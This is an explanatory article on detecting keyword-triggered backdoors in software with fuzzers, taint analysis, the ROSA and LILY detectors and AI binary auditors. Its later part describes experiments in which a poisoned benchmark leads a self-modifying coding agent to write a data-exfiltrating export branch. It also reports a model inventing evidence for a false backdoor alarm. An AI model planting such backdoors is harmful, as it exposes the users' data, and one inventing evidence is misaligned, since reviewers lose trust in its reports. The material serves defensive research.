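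Reviewers at this company had too many changes of every kind to read, and the decline does not seem to come from their paying less attention to AI-written changes in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to receive a human review. After the June 2025 target, they also received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to approval and merging. Earlier studies that He and colleagues cite found that agents' pull requests were merged faster than human ones, but were accepted less often and discussed more analytically. The speed finding conflicts with the delay at this company, so how closely people read an agent's changes probably varies with the setting.

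This is one unusual company, which put no limit on spending for AI tools and had made the number of pull requests a public target. Other firms may have seen smaller increases in output, and so less pressure on their reviewers.

Busy reviewers may also rely on the agent's own description of a change, which is not independent evidence of what the change does.

The company's usual measures of quality stayed steady. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss some defects. They would miss a keyword-triggered backdoor, because developers undo or fix a change when somebody notices a problem, and the library's directory would still give every ordinary visitor the right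 phone extension.

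## Finding it by testing and by analysing the code

The keyword in the library's directory, "bluebird", is eight lower-case letters long. There are 26⁸ such strings, or about 2.09 × 10¹¹, so a tester who sends a million random ones has about a 5 in a million chance of hitting the keyword. Trying every possible string at a thousand requests a second would take more than six years.

The search becomes trivial if the program compares the keyword one letter at a time and the tester can see how many letters matched. Each letter then takes at most 26 tries to find, so an eight-letter word takes at most 8 × 26 = 208.

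| Possible characters | Tries needed if the tester sees only the reply | Tries needed if the tester sees how many characters matched |
|---|---|---|
| 26 lower-case letters | 26⁸, about 209 billion | 8 × 26 = 208 |
| 62 letters and digits | 62⁸, about 218 trillion | 8 × 62 = 496 |

An ordinary word is easier to guess than these figures suggest. A list of 100,000 English words would probably include "bluebird", and the tester could send the whole list in under two minutes. A word list doesn't work against a random string. The tester also doesn't know how long the keyword is, which part of a request it belongs in, or whether the program has one at all.

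### Coverage reports

Visitors to the website can't see how far a comparison got, because "bluebirx" and "zzzzzzzz" get the same reply, "No such person". The library's developers can find out more by running the program with tools that record what happens inside it.

A coverage tool records which lines of a program ran during its tests. If the developers test the directory with Ines Okafor, Tom Reyes and Anna Bell, every line of the function runs except "return STAFF". The coverage report marks that line as untested, and anyone who checks it in the code can see the keyword on the line above.

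Most programs have many untested lines, usually for ordinary reasons. Code that handles a full disk, for example, rarely runs in a test. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) studied 337 changes to 12 open-source projects and found that fuzzing could reach, on average, about 32 per cent of the changed code. They mainly blame weak harnesses, the small programs developers write to feed generated inputs to their code. They report that with modern harnesses, coverage of such changes is usually close to complete.

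New code that no test reaches is still worth inspecting. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest that the XZ attackers may have disabled the project's automatic fuzzing because it could have drawn attention to a part of the program that had suddenly become hard to reach.

Coverage also shows only that a line ran, not that its output was right. If whoever wrote the branch also wrote a test that sends "bluebird" and expects the full directory back, the coverage report will show the line as tested.

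### Fuzzing past the comparison

A graybox fuzzer, such as the free tool AFL++, uses coverage to choose its inputs. It randomly changes an existing input, runs the program, and keeps the new input if the program did something it hadn't done before. It then changes the kept inputs further, gradually reaching deeper parts of the program.

A comparison with a whole word blocks this process. The program takes the same path for "bluebirx" as for "zzzzzzzz", so the fuzzer gets no signal that "bluebirx" is close and is back to searching 209 billion strings. One remedy is to rebuild the program to compare one character at a time. When an input starting with "b" passes the first comparison, the fuzzer keeps it and searches for the next letter from there. A real fuzzer needs more than 208 tries, because it changes characters in random places and uses symbols as well as letters, but the search is now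 feasible.

*REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) describes a fuzzer that skips the letter-by-letter search. It uses the fact that programs often compare part of their input with a fixed value after changing the input very little or not at all. For each new input it keeps, the fuzzer does one slower run that records both sides of every comparison. If it has sent the name "testname" to the library's directory, it records that the program compared "testname" with "bluebird". It then finds "testname" in the request and replaces it with "bluebird", so the next run takes the hidden branch.

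Because the fuzzer does the slow run only once per new input, the millions of other runs go at full speed. The researchers tested it on LAVA-M, a standard set of programs with planted bugs. The fuzzer missed only two of the 2,265 listed bugs and found more than 300 unlisted ones. AFL++ has since adopted the technique, along with comparison splitting.

The technique fails when the program transforms the input into something the fuzzer can't recognise before comparing it. Aschermann and colleagues' method can handle simple encodings and checksums (short numbers used to detect damaged data), but not a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns text into a number from which nobody can feasibly recover the text. If a program compares hashes, the fuzzer can find the stored hash, but copying it into the request won't produce a match. The digital signature in the XZ backdoor blocks the search in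 a similar way.

### Recognising a wrong reply

A fuzzer that sends "bluebird" may still report nothing. Most fuzzers look for crashes, sometimes with extra checks for memory errors, and the library's program sends a well-formed reply instead of crashing. The fuzzer keeps "bluebird" because it reached new code. The developers could examine every input it kept, but there are usually too many. In the experiments on ROSA, the backdoor detector that Kokkonis and colleagues published in 2025, AFL++ kept between 167 and 12,104 inputs on average, depending on the program.

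In testing, an "oracle" is the rule for deciding whether a run went wrong. ROSA combines AFL++ with an oracle designed for backdoors. This oracle is based on the assumption that inputs which take similar paths through a program should have similar effects on the computer. For example, every wrong password should lead to an error message. If one wrong password makes the program start another program, ROSA reports it.

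ROSA begins by fuzzing the program for one minute and storing an input for each distinct path it finds. This assumes that such a short run will rarely hit the keyword. ROSA then fuzzes for several hours. For each new input, it looks up the stored input with the most similar path and compares the types of system call the two runs made.

In a small example from the researchers, the new input takes steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 through the program and makes the system calls "read" and "open". Stored input A took steps 1 and 3, and stored input B took only step 2. ROSA chooses A for the comparison because it differs from the new input in two steps, while B differs in three. A made an "open" call but no "read" call, and that one difference is enough for ROSA to report the new input as suspicious.

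Some reports are false alarms, because a rare but legitimate function can also make unusual calls. Someone has to rerun both inputs and judge whether the difference gives the user something they shouldn't have. This took the researchers about two minutes per report.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on their collection of seventeen backdoors. They ran it ten times on each, for eight hours at a time, and did ten more runs on a Belkin router program. ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of the 180 runs, or 87 per cent, after an hour and a half on average. The Linksys router backdoor took about a minute and a half to find, while one planted in a sound library took about five hours.

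ROSA recognised the trigger whenever AFL++ produced it, but AFL++ never produced it in any of the 24 failed runs. Ten of those runs were on the Belkin program, using AFL++'s standard starting inputs for web servers. When the researchers started instead from simpler requests that contained little except a web address, ROSA found the backdoor in seven of ten runs. Their claim that ROSA detects all seventeen backdoors therefore depends on somebody having guessed where in the request the Belkin trigger might be.

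In about 6 per cent of runs, the keyword turned up in the first minute, while ROSA was still collecting its examples of normal behaviour. This never prevented detection, because the same backdoor could also be triggered along other paths for which ROSA had clean examples.

The researchers measured false alarms by how many reports an expert would have to check, in random order, for a 95 per cent chance of finding a real trigger. The average was seven, or about a quarter of an hour's work. The worst case was the database program SQLite, which averaged 26.

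### Checking each change

Hours of fuzzing and seven manual checks may be acceptable before a company installs a router, but they are too much for every change a coding agent proposes. Kokkonis and colleagues designed LILY, ROSA's 2026 successor, to check a change or a new release in ten minutes without human help.

LILY compares two versions of a program. It reports an input only if the new version responds with a combination of system calls that the old version doesn't make for the same input and that the new version never makes on a stored set of ordinary inputs. Requiring both conditions removes most false alarms. A new feature may legitimately make new calls, but the program usually makes them on some of the ordinary inputs too.

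The researchers tested LILY on thirteen of the seventeen programs, leaving out the routers because they didn't have the source code. They repeated each check twenty times.

| What LILY checked | Backdoors caught | False alarms | False alarms if LILY reported everything unusual | False alarms if LILY reported everything new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single changes | 233 of 260 runs (90%) | 17 of 8,640 runs (0.2%) | 14% | 10% |
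| Whole releases | 828 of 1,000 runs (83%) | 43 of 1,000 runs (4.3%) | 20% | 58% |

LILY also identifies specific lines for the reviewer to inspect. Some of the releases differed from their predecessors by about two million lines, but LILY's reports highlighted an average of twelve lines or fewer for every program. The tampered vsftpd release differed by 1,407 lines, and LILY highlighted seven, including the one that starts the command shell.

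Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that LILY would have stopped the attacks on ProFTPD, vsftpd and PHP. This conclusion is convincing for vsftpd, whose backdoor LILY caught in every run. But it caught the ProFTPD backdoor in only 34 of 80 release checks, which the researchers attribute to immature harnesses for the older releases. A project that ran a single ten-minute check would have had a better than even chance of missing it.

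ROSA and LILY would probably not report the library's backdoor. They compare the types of system calls and ignore the data those calls carry, so even if the fuzzer found "bluebird", the run would probably look the same as any failed search.

Kokkonis and colleagues accept that a backdoor could escape detection by making only ordinary combinations of calls, but they think this would be hard in practice. Some of the backdoors in their collection use only types of call that the program already makes, and LILY still caught them. ROSA found both of the backdoors that mainly read data, the Linksys one in all ten runs and the file-reading one planted in Lua in nine. However, opening a file to get at the secret requires a call that can reveal the backdoor, and the library's program doesn't have to open one.

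### Noninterference

To recognise this kind of leak, the tester needs a rule for what a reply may contain. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines one called noninterference. Applied to secret data, it means that what an unauthorised user sees must not depend on that data.

Their definition is about users and commands. They treat a system as a machine that moves from one state to another with each command and shows each user an output that depends on the current state. Let G and H be groups of users, and let A be a set of commands. Take any sequence of commands, w, in which each command carries the name of the user who gave it. Now delete every command in A that a member of G gave, and call the shorter sequence w′. Members of G using the commands in A do not interfere with H if

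```
output to u after w  =  output to u after w′
```

for every possible sequence w and every user u in H.

In the library, G is the payroll clerk, A is the set of commands for entering salaries and home addresses, and H is the public. The clerk also enters job titles and phone extensions, but the commands for these aren't in A because the information is public. Suppose the clerk enters Ines Okafor's title and extension, then her salary of 31,000, and a visitor types her name. The visitor sees "Librarian, ext. 12" whether or not the clerk entered the salary. If the visitor types "bluebird" instead, the reply includes 31,000 only if the clerk entered it. Noninterference must hold for every possible sequence of commands, so this one is enough to show that the program violates it.

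For a program that handles each request separately, like the directory, the rule has a simpler form:

```
reply(request, public data, secret data 1)  =  reply(request, public data, secret data 2)
```

This must be true for every request, all public data and any two versions of the secret data.

Developers can test this directly by setting up two copies of the directory with the same names, titles and extensions but different invented salaries and addresses, sending both the same requests, and comparing the replies. The replies will be the same for Ines Okafor and Anna Bell but different for "bluebird". A fuzzer could use this comparison as its oracle in place of ROSA's comparison of system calls. The developers would have to ignore differences with other causes, such as the time of day printed on a page. They would still need the fuzzer to find the keyword, because both copies give the same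 reply to every request that doesn't trigger the leak.

Strict noninterference also rules out some disclosures that an organisation wants to make. If the library publishes its average salary, 30,250, that figure changes whenever the clerk changes anybody's pay. A login page breaks the rule too, since its reply depends on the stored password. Goguen and Meseguer allow for policies that permit deliberate releases of information, but the people responsible for the system have to write those policies down.

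Permitted information can also reveal more than intended, a problem that Goguen and Meseguer explicitly leave aside. The directory has only two employees, so Ines can double the published average salary, subtract her own, and learn that Tom Reyes earns 29,500.

### Taint analysis

Taint analysis can examine every path in the code, whereas nobody can test every possible request. The researchers who studied hidden inputs in Android apps used it to trace what users typed. To look for leaks, developers trace the secret data instead. They mark the places where it enters the program and the places it must not reach, and the tool reports any route between them.

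For the directory, the developers mark the salary and address fields as secret and the reply to the public as somewhere secret data must not go. When the tool analyses the function and reaches the comparison with "bluebird", it follows both possible outcomes, without working out which input would make the two sides match. If they match, the function returns the whole of STAFF, which contains the marked fields, so the tool gives a warning. If they don't, the function returns a title and an extension, or "No such person", and the tool gives no warning.

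The keyword's length doesn't affect this analysis. The tool would give the same warning for a keyword of fifty random characters, or for a hash comparison that no fuzzer could get past. It would also warn about a legitimate export function whose developer forgot the permission check.

The tool only approximates noninterference. It assumes that every branch can be taken, so it also follows combinations of branches that can't occur together. Goguen and Meseguer complained in 1982 that techniques for tracing information flow leave the analyst with many cases that cannot occur. A crude tool may also mark all of STAFF as secret because part of it is, and then warn about the line that correctly returns a job title.

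Permitted disclosures also cause false alarms. The clerk's payroll page sends salaries to a browser, and the public page with the average salary uses every salary in its calculation, so marked data reaches a reply in both cases. The tool can't detect that the library allows this, because the permission is in a policy document or not written down at all. Developers therefore give the tool exceptions, for example that salaries may go to a requester who has passed the payroll login. These exceptions have to be narrow. If developers declared all data safe once it had passed through the function that formats replies, the tool would stop reporting the backdoor too.

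A simple taint tool can also miss leaks, because it follows data only when the program copies it. Lecture slides from the University of Oregon give an example of a leak without copying. A program sets x to 1 if y is 0, and to 0 otherwise. It never copies y, but anyone who sees x can tell whether y is 0. More thorough tools track this kind of dependence, but they also raise more false alarms.

The result also depends on which fields are marked as secret. If the library starts recording its employees' medical leave and nobody marks the new field as secret, the tool won't catch a leak of that data.

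### Ranking the fixed strings

Analysts can also start from the keyword. *Stringer* (Thomas, Chothia and Garcia, 2017) describes a tool for examining firmware, the software inside devices such as routers, which manufacturers rarely publish as source code. The tool finds the functions that compare data and works out which fixed strings an input must match to reach each block of code. It then scores each string by how much it influences which code runs. In the directory, an input must match "bluebird" to reach the line that returns everything.

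The analyst gets a ranked list of strings and has to decide which are suspicious. The description of *Strngr*, a later rewrite of the tool, calls this ranking a starting point for manual analysis. Most of the strings will be innocent. A file server, for instance, has to compare each request with the names of all the commands it supports.

Kokkonis and colleagues tried to compare ROSA with four earlier backdoor detectors, but Stringer was the only one they could obtain and run. Stringer found four of their seventeen backdoors, three within seconds and the other in six minutes. An analyst using Stringer would have had to check an average of 308 strings per program, compared with seven reports for ROSA.

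The developers of a competing tool produced these figures, and they tested Stringer mostly on programs unlike the firmware it was made for. Even so, it is surprising that Stringer missed the fixed password the developers had planted in sudo, because sudo compares that password with the user's input in a single line, much as the directory does with "bluebird". A list of fixed strings may therefore miss even a simple keyword.

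When the source code is available, a developer can search for every place where the program compares part of a request with a fixed value, and then ask who would send that value.

### AI models as backdoor finders

An AI model can take a program's purpose into account, which a fuzzer or a taint tool can't. It might flag the word "bluebird" in a staff directory's code because the word serves no purpose there. BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the software company Quesma, measures how well models find planted backdoors without the source code, which is harder.

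In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors by hand to open-source network programs, including lighttpd, a web server, and dnsmasq, which assigns network addresses to devices. They compiled the programs into machine code and gave them to AI agents with reverse-engineering tools, which translate machine code back into a more readable form. In most tasks, the agent had to say whether the program contained a backdoor and locate the function responsible. The researchers did not try hard to hide the backdoors and thought a skilled person would find them fairly easily.

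The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49 per cent of the tasks, compared with 44 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 37 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also included clean programs, and in 28 per cent of those attempts the models reported a backdoor or another problem that didn't exist.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives later results for 26 models on 33 tasks, with little improvement in the top score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also reached 49 per cent, with false alarms on 17 per cent of clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46 per cent of the backdoors with no false alarms at its highest reasoning setting, but only 9 per cent at its ordinary setting. The newer GPT-5.4 reached only 18 per cent at its highest setting. With only 33 tasks, the figure of no false alarms must rest on a small number of clean programs. These scores are from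 early 2026, and AI companies have released stronger models since, so the scores may well understate what current models can do.

The researchers added a function to lighttpd that runs a command if a web request contains a particular undocumented header, a labelled line that accompanies the request. Claude Opus 4.5 first searched the program for suspicious text and found nothing. It then listed the system functions that the program used, noticed one that runs commands, and traced it to the backdoor within five minutes. It was helped by the backdoor function's name, which mentioned a "debug header" and was still readable in the compiled file.

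In dnsmasq, the backdoor ran a command contained in a network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and the line that starts a shell, but it classified the line as part of a legitimate feature that runs scripts. It never checked where the command came from. A taint analysis would have checked this first, by marking network messages as untrusted and tracing them to the shell.

These results are hard to apply to the library's directory. In both cases above, the backdoor ran commands, and the models found the important line by searching for functions that do so. The directory's backdoor uses no such function. Grabowski and colleagues also report that models struggle when a backdoor resembles a legitimate way in, and a lookup that returns directory records closely resembles one. However, a model that reviews source code can see the names, the comments and the word "bluebird", so its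 task should be much easier than the one in BinaryAudit, although the benchmark doesn't measure the difference.

False alarms matter a lot because most programs have no backdoor. Suppose one program in a thousand has a backdoor, and a company scans 100,000 programs with a model that finds 49 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 17 per cent of clean programs. The model would find 49 of the 100 backdoors and raise about 17,000 false alarms, so only about one warning in 350 would be real. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical detector would need a false alarm rate below 0.001 per cent.

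A model can also support a false alarm with invented evidence. Gemini 3 Pro reported that one server would run any command a user supplied as the value of a time setting, and it described the function that supposedly did this. The source code showed that the program read the value as a number and never ran it.

ROSA's and LILY's reports are easier to check because each includes an input that anyone can run again. If a model reports a backdoor in the directory, developers can likewise ask it for the exact request that triggers the backdoor, then send that request to a test copy filled with invented salaries. The test takes only a few minutes, and it confirms the claim if the salaries come back. Otherwise, the claim remains unproven.

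## How a poisoned benchmark could teach an agent to write the backdoor

A poisoned benchmark is a set of practice tasks designed so that an agent learns to write insecure code as it gets better at them. The idea adapts an older attack on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code.

### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how to plant a backdoor in the Unix login program without leaving a trace of it in any source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave it as his Turing Award lecture.

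Thompson began by altering the compiler. Whenever it recognised the source code of the login program, it mistranslated that code so that the finished program accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. This is a keyword-triggered backdoor, with the known password as the trigger and access to any account as the payload. The login program's source code was clean, so reading it would not have revealed the backdoor.

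But anyone who read the compiler's source code would have become suspicious, so Thompson made the compiler recognise its own source code too and insert both alterations whenever it compiled that code. He had to compile the altered source only once, and after installing the result as the official compiler, he could restore the original source. If a programmer later recompiled the clean source, the installed compiler produced another altered compiler.

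The lecture includes a harmless example of how a compiler can retain something its source no longer contains. C programmers write "\v" for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. To add "\v" to the compiler, Thompson put the number 11 in its source and compiled it. He could then replace the number with "\v", because the new compiler already translated "\v" to 11. Later compilers would do the same, although the number no longer appeared in the source.

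Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs.

### An attacker who supplies only the benchmark

A self-modifying agent also writes its own next version, so Roesner and Kohno treated it as a modern compiler and tested whether an attacker could corrupt it from outside.

Roesner and Kohno's attacker controls only the benchmark, including its tests and how they produce a score. Unlike Thompson, who could edit his compiler, this attacker cannot edit the agent, its scaffold or the model it runs on. The seed agent, the unmodified agent from which self-modification starts, is clean. The attacker might publish a new benchmark and wait for somebody to use it, or circulate an altered copy of a well-known one.

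The attack succeeds only if later versions of the agent often write the flaw on held-out tasks, which neither require nor suggest it. Suppose the library's developers download some exercises in handling records, let their agent improve itself on them, and then ask it to build a staff directory. If the attack has worked, the directory's code contains a branch that nobody asked for, which returns every record when it receives the keyword. Whoever wrote the exercises may know the keyword but still has to find a program the agent has written in order to use it.

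This remains a hypothetical case. Roesner and Kohno tested three research systems and knew of no production software written with any of them.

An attacker who poisons a benchmark also has less control than Thompson had. Thompson wrote the code that inserted his backdoor, so it worked every time, whereas a poisoned benchmark works only if a model learns the wrong lesson from the tasks and then applies it elsewhere.

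### The self-modification loop

The agent first tries to solve the benchmark's tasks. The evaluator runs the hidden tests on the agent's code and scores it. The system also keeps a transcript of what the model wrote and which commands it ran.

A model then reads the transcripts, works out why the agent failed some tasks, and proposes a change to the scaffold. The agent makes the change, and the evaluator scores the new version on the benchmark. Each round is called a generation.

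For example, an agent might keep failing because it replaces a whole file when it needs to change only one line. The diagnosis could include a proposal for a better editing tool. Once the agent has built the tool, it makes fewer mistakes on these tasks and probably on others.

The model's weights stay the same. Whatever the agent learns is in its scaffold, as program code or written instructions that a person can read, whereas Thompson's attack left nothing to read in the source. His alteration also reinserted itself. The closest match here would be a flaw that survives while the agent keeps improving on clean tasks. Roesner and Kohno observed this with another flaw but did not test it with the backdoor.

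People have good reason to run such loops because the loops can raise scores considerably. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that their agent went from solving 20 per cent to 50 per cent of the tasks they used from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. The run produced 80 new agents, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

They also warned that changes made only to improve benchmark results might introduce vulnerabilities, and that the loop could amplify the problem over successive generations if the benchmark did not measure security. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents.

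### How the score chooses the next parent

The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, keeps an archive of earlier agents and picks some of them as parents for new ones. It excludes agents with a perfect score and gives each of the others a weight:

```
weight = 1 / (1 + e^(-10 × (score - 0.5)))  ×  1 / (1 + children)
```

Here, "children" is the number of agents that were already made from this one and can still edit code. An agent's chance of being selected is its weight divided by the total weight of eligible agents.

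Suppose the archive holds two agents without children, one scoring 0.8 and the other 0.2. Their weights are about 0.953 and 0.047, so the DGM picks the better one about 95 per cent of the time. Once that agent has one working child, its weight halves and its chance of being picked falls to about 91 per cent. The weaker agent always has some chance of being picked, because an unpromising change can lead to a useful one later.

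If the hidden tests require a backdoor, an agent that writes it gets a higher score and is likely to have more descendants. If the tests don't check for the backdoor, writing it doesn't change the agent's score, so selection neither favours nor disfavours agents that write it.

### Tools and instructions

The three systems that Roesner and Kohno tested differ in how they choose and make changes.

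| System | What plans the change | Which agent it starts from | Guidance on what to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | A separate model with a fixed diagnosis prompt | Any imperfect agent in the archive, with a preference for high scores and few children | Make general improvements and avoid fixes for one task |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) | The best agent so far | The best agent so far | Make the agent better at writing code |
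| Hyperagents | A "meta agent" that can also rewrite itself | Agents from an archive, chosen much as in the DGM | Change any part of the agent's code |

In the DGM experiments, the flaw had to enter through a tool. A program the agent writes for a task runs separately from the agent and can't call the agent's tools, so a tool can put a backdoor in the program only by supplying code for the model to copy into it. For example, a tool might produce a ready-made record handler whenever the agent needs one.

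*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, which chooses its best agent using a formula that gives half the weight to benchmark score and a quarter each to low cost and speed. That agent reviews the earlier results, then picks one improvement and makes it. Over 15 rounds, SICA's success rate on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17 to 53 per cent.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the DGM that combines a task agent, which solves the tasks, with a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. The DGM's diagnosis step is fixed, but a hyperagent can change how it plans its own improvements. Its score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent.

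In Roesner and Kohno's experiments with other flaws, SICA and Hyperagents wrote insecure instructions to themselves. For the backdoor, such an instruction might be to give every record handler an export mode. The model reads it before starting each new task, without the agent having to call a tool.

The difference between tools and instructions is less strict than this suggests, because both systems can edit their own code. SICA built itself better file-editing tools in the original experiments, and a hyperagent wrote a program to track its performance. Either could in principle write a tool that produces backdoors.

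These three are a small sample of such systems. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which came after the DGM, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works.

### What has to happen before the flaw spreads

The backdoor has to get through several steps to reach a held-out task:

1. The agent writes the backdoor, or fails a test because it left the backdoor out, and the transcript or test results show this.
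2. The diagnosis proposes a tool or instruction that would add the backdoor to other programs.
3. The agent makes that change without removing the backdoor.
4. The changed agent, or a descendant that keeps the change, survives selection.
5. On a new task, the agent uses the tool or follows the instruction even though the task doesn't call for a backdoor.

A failure at any step stops the attack. A full DGM run takes roughly a thousand model calls, so Roesner and Kohno first tested the early steps separately, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. They also used an altered DGM diagnosis prompt, which makes these results more favourable to the attacker than those from the original system would be.

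| What Roesner and Kohno measured | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Seed agent wrote the backdoor on poisoned tasks | 10 of 10 solutions | 10 of 10 solutions |
| Seed agent wrote the backdoor on clean tasks | 0 of 10 solutions | 0 of 10 solutions |
| Diagnosis proposed a tool that would write the backdoor | 7 of 40 proposals | 9 of 40 proposals |
| Agent built the backdoor into the tool | 5 of 24 attempts | 6 of 24 attempts |

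The models would write a backdoor for a task that contained one, but only about a fifth of the proposals would have passed it on to other programs. Even when Roesner and Kohno selected only those proposals, the agent left the backdoor out of the tool in about three-quarters of its attempts. In earlier trials, they had seen agents sometimes return to safe coding practices at this stage.

Multiplying the last two rates gives a rough estimate of the probability that a diagnosis would lead to a tool that writes the backdoor. This is about 5.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B (9/40 × 6/24) and 3.6 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. If an agent had 12 independent chances at these rates, the probability of at least one such tool would be about 50 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B and 36 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. The chances are not independent, however, because each generation builds on earlier changes. The tool would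 also have to survive selection and affect new tasks.

### Two versions of the backdoor benchmark

Roesner and Kohno's backdoor tasks involve a record handler that should return one record, and the backdoor is the export branch from the clinic example. They compared two versions of the benchmark with a clean one.

In the Backdoor-Optional version, the reference solutions contain the backdoor but no test checks for it, so an agent can get full marks with an ordinary handler. In Backdoor-Required, the hidden tests check for the backdoor, and an agent that leaves it out fails.

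If a benchmark's tests require the backdoor, the agent has a reason to learn it, but anyone who reads the tests can see that they require the software to return records the requester shouldn't receive. Roesner and Kohno say that a benchmark that explicitly rewards a flaw is probably easier to detect. The attacker could make the benchmark look more innocent by not rewarding the backdoor, but then the agent would have no reason to learn it.

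The DGM evolved for 12 generations in each run, again with the altered diagnosis prompt. SICA and Hyperagents ran for four generations with their original improvement prompts. Hyperagents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, because the other models tested could not produce working improvements in that system.

| System and model | Benchmark | Generation of the tested agent | Score on that benchmark | What the agent had added to itself | Held-out solutions with the backdoor |
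|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, gpt-oss-120b | Optional, run 1 | 7 | 1.0 | A tool that always writes the backdoor | 0 of 30 |
| DGM, gpt-oss-120b | Optional, run 2 | 7 | 1.0 | A tool that writes the backdoor on request | 0 of 30 |
| DGM, gpt-oss-120b | Required, one run | 12 | 0.0 | General workflow improvements | Not applicable |
| DGM, gpt-oss-120b | Clean, two runs | 4 and 10 | 1.0 in both | Tools without the backdoor | 0 of 30 in both |
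| DGM, Qwen3.5-397B | Optional, run 1 | 12 | 1.0 | A tool that copies the backdoor if the project already has it | 0 of 30 |
| DGM, Qwen3.5-397B | Optional, run 2 | 11 | 1.0 | A tool that copies the backdoor if the project already has it | 0 of 30 |
| DGM, Qwen3.5-397B | Required, run 1 | 11 | 0.8 | A tool that always writes the backdoor, with extra keywords | 12 of 30 |
| DGM, Qwen3.5-397B | Required, run 2 | 12 | 0.2 | A tool that copies the backdoor if the project or its tests already have it | 0 of 30 |
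| DGM, Qwen3.5-397B | Clean, two runs | 12 and 12 | 1.0 in both | Tools without the backdoor | 0 of 30 in both |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | Required, one run | 4 | 0.0 | General workflow improvements | Not applicable |
| Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 | Required, one run | 4 | 0.0 | General workflow improvements | Not applicable |

One of the nine poisoned runs produced an agent that wrote the backdoor on held-out tasks.

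### Why the optional version failed

None of the 120 solutions to held-out tasks from the four Backdoor-Optional runs contained the backdoor. In one run, gpt-oss-120b had built a tool that always wrote the backdoor, but the agent never called the tool on those tasks.

Roesner and Kohno set up this test in a way that favored the attack. When a later agent had lost its backdoor-writing tool, they used the best-scoring earlier agent that still had one. Both gpt-oss-120b agents in this group came from generation 7, and neither was the one Roesner and Kohno would expect a user to take from its run.

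The tools that Qwen3.5-397B built searched the project's code and reproduced the export branch only if it was already there. They could copy an existing backdoor into another part of the same program, but they would not add one to a new staff directory.

Roesner and Kohno conclude that the optional tests put too little pressure on the DGM to write a tool that always adds the backdoor. The selection formula supports this, since an agent gained nothing by writing it.

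### The one success

In its first Backdoor-Required run, Qwen3.5-397B built a tool that added the export branch to every handler. The resulting agent wrote the backdoor in 12 of its 30 held-out solutions. The handlers responded to the words "export", "list" and "all", a wider set than any benchmark task had used. Anyone who sent one of these words as the request's mode received the whole store, including a record the researchers had marked "SECRET", although the tasks had asked for only a single record.

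This agent also scored best in its run, so a user would probably have adopted it. Roesner and Kohno point out that the user would then have a code generator that silently adds a way to extract data.

The agent never called its backdoor-writing tool on the held-out tasks. The model wrote the branch directly into its solutions. A DGM agent gives the model a description of each available tool, and this description may have been enough to suggest the branch, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

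Most of the other 18 solutions were handlers too badly formed to run, so the agent failed completely on at least ten of its 30 attempts at simple tasks. This makes the result less worrying than the 40 per cent figure alone suggests, because developers who tried the agent on their own work might have noticed how poor it was and rejected it before they found the backdoor. However, the agent scored 0.8 on the poisoned benchmark, and that score did not indicate how often it would fail elsewhere.

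The second run with the same model and benchmark ended with a conditional tool, a score of 0.2 and no backdoors in 30 held-out solutions. One success in two runs shows that this outcome is possible but gives little idea of how often it would occur. The 30 solutions from a run all come from the same evolved agent, so they can't make up for having so few runs.

The model gpt-oss-120b did worse on the required version. After 12 generations, it still failed every task and had made only general improvements. Roesner and Kohno could not tell whether it was unable or unwilling to build a tool that wrote the backdoor.

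### What SICA and Hyperagents did instead

SICA and Hyperagents also scored zero on Backdoor-Required, although both correctly identified the missing export mode as the cause of their failures. They tried to improve more general skills, such as handling hidden modes in tests, and neither turned the finding into a rule for later programs.

They respond much as a sensible programmer might. If one customer's test fails because a program lacks an export function, the programmer may add the function to that program or read the next specification more carefully, but would not normally add an export function to every later program.

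The comparison with the DGM is not entirely fair, because each system had only one run of four generations, while the successful DGM agent came from generation 11. SICA had learned to disable a security check on web connections within two generations, but a backdoor may take longer. Roesner and Kohno accept that more generations might have produced a backdoor instruction, though they saw no progress toward one.

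The successful DGM run and the failed SICA run both used Qwen3.5-397B, so the model alone does not determine the outcome. The runs differed in scaffold, improvement prompt and number of generations, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

### The changed diagnosis prompt

The successful run also depended on a change to the diagnosis prompt that the attacker could not have made. In early trials with the original DGM, Roesner and Kohno saw no tools that wrote insecure code into solutions. The diagnosis kept producing ideas for better ways of working, such as improved file editing or more testing, so they rewrote part of the prompt.

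The original prompt told the diagnosing model to improve the agent's general coding abilities "rather than issue-specific fixes". Roesner and Kohno removed this and similar instructions. In the new prompt, they wrote that tools for a particular kind of problem were welcome, and they encouraged tools that write reusable code directly into a solution. They call the change substantial and say it falls outside their threat model.

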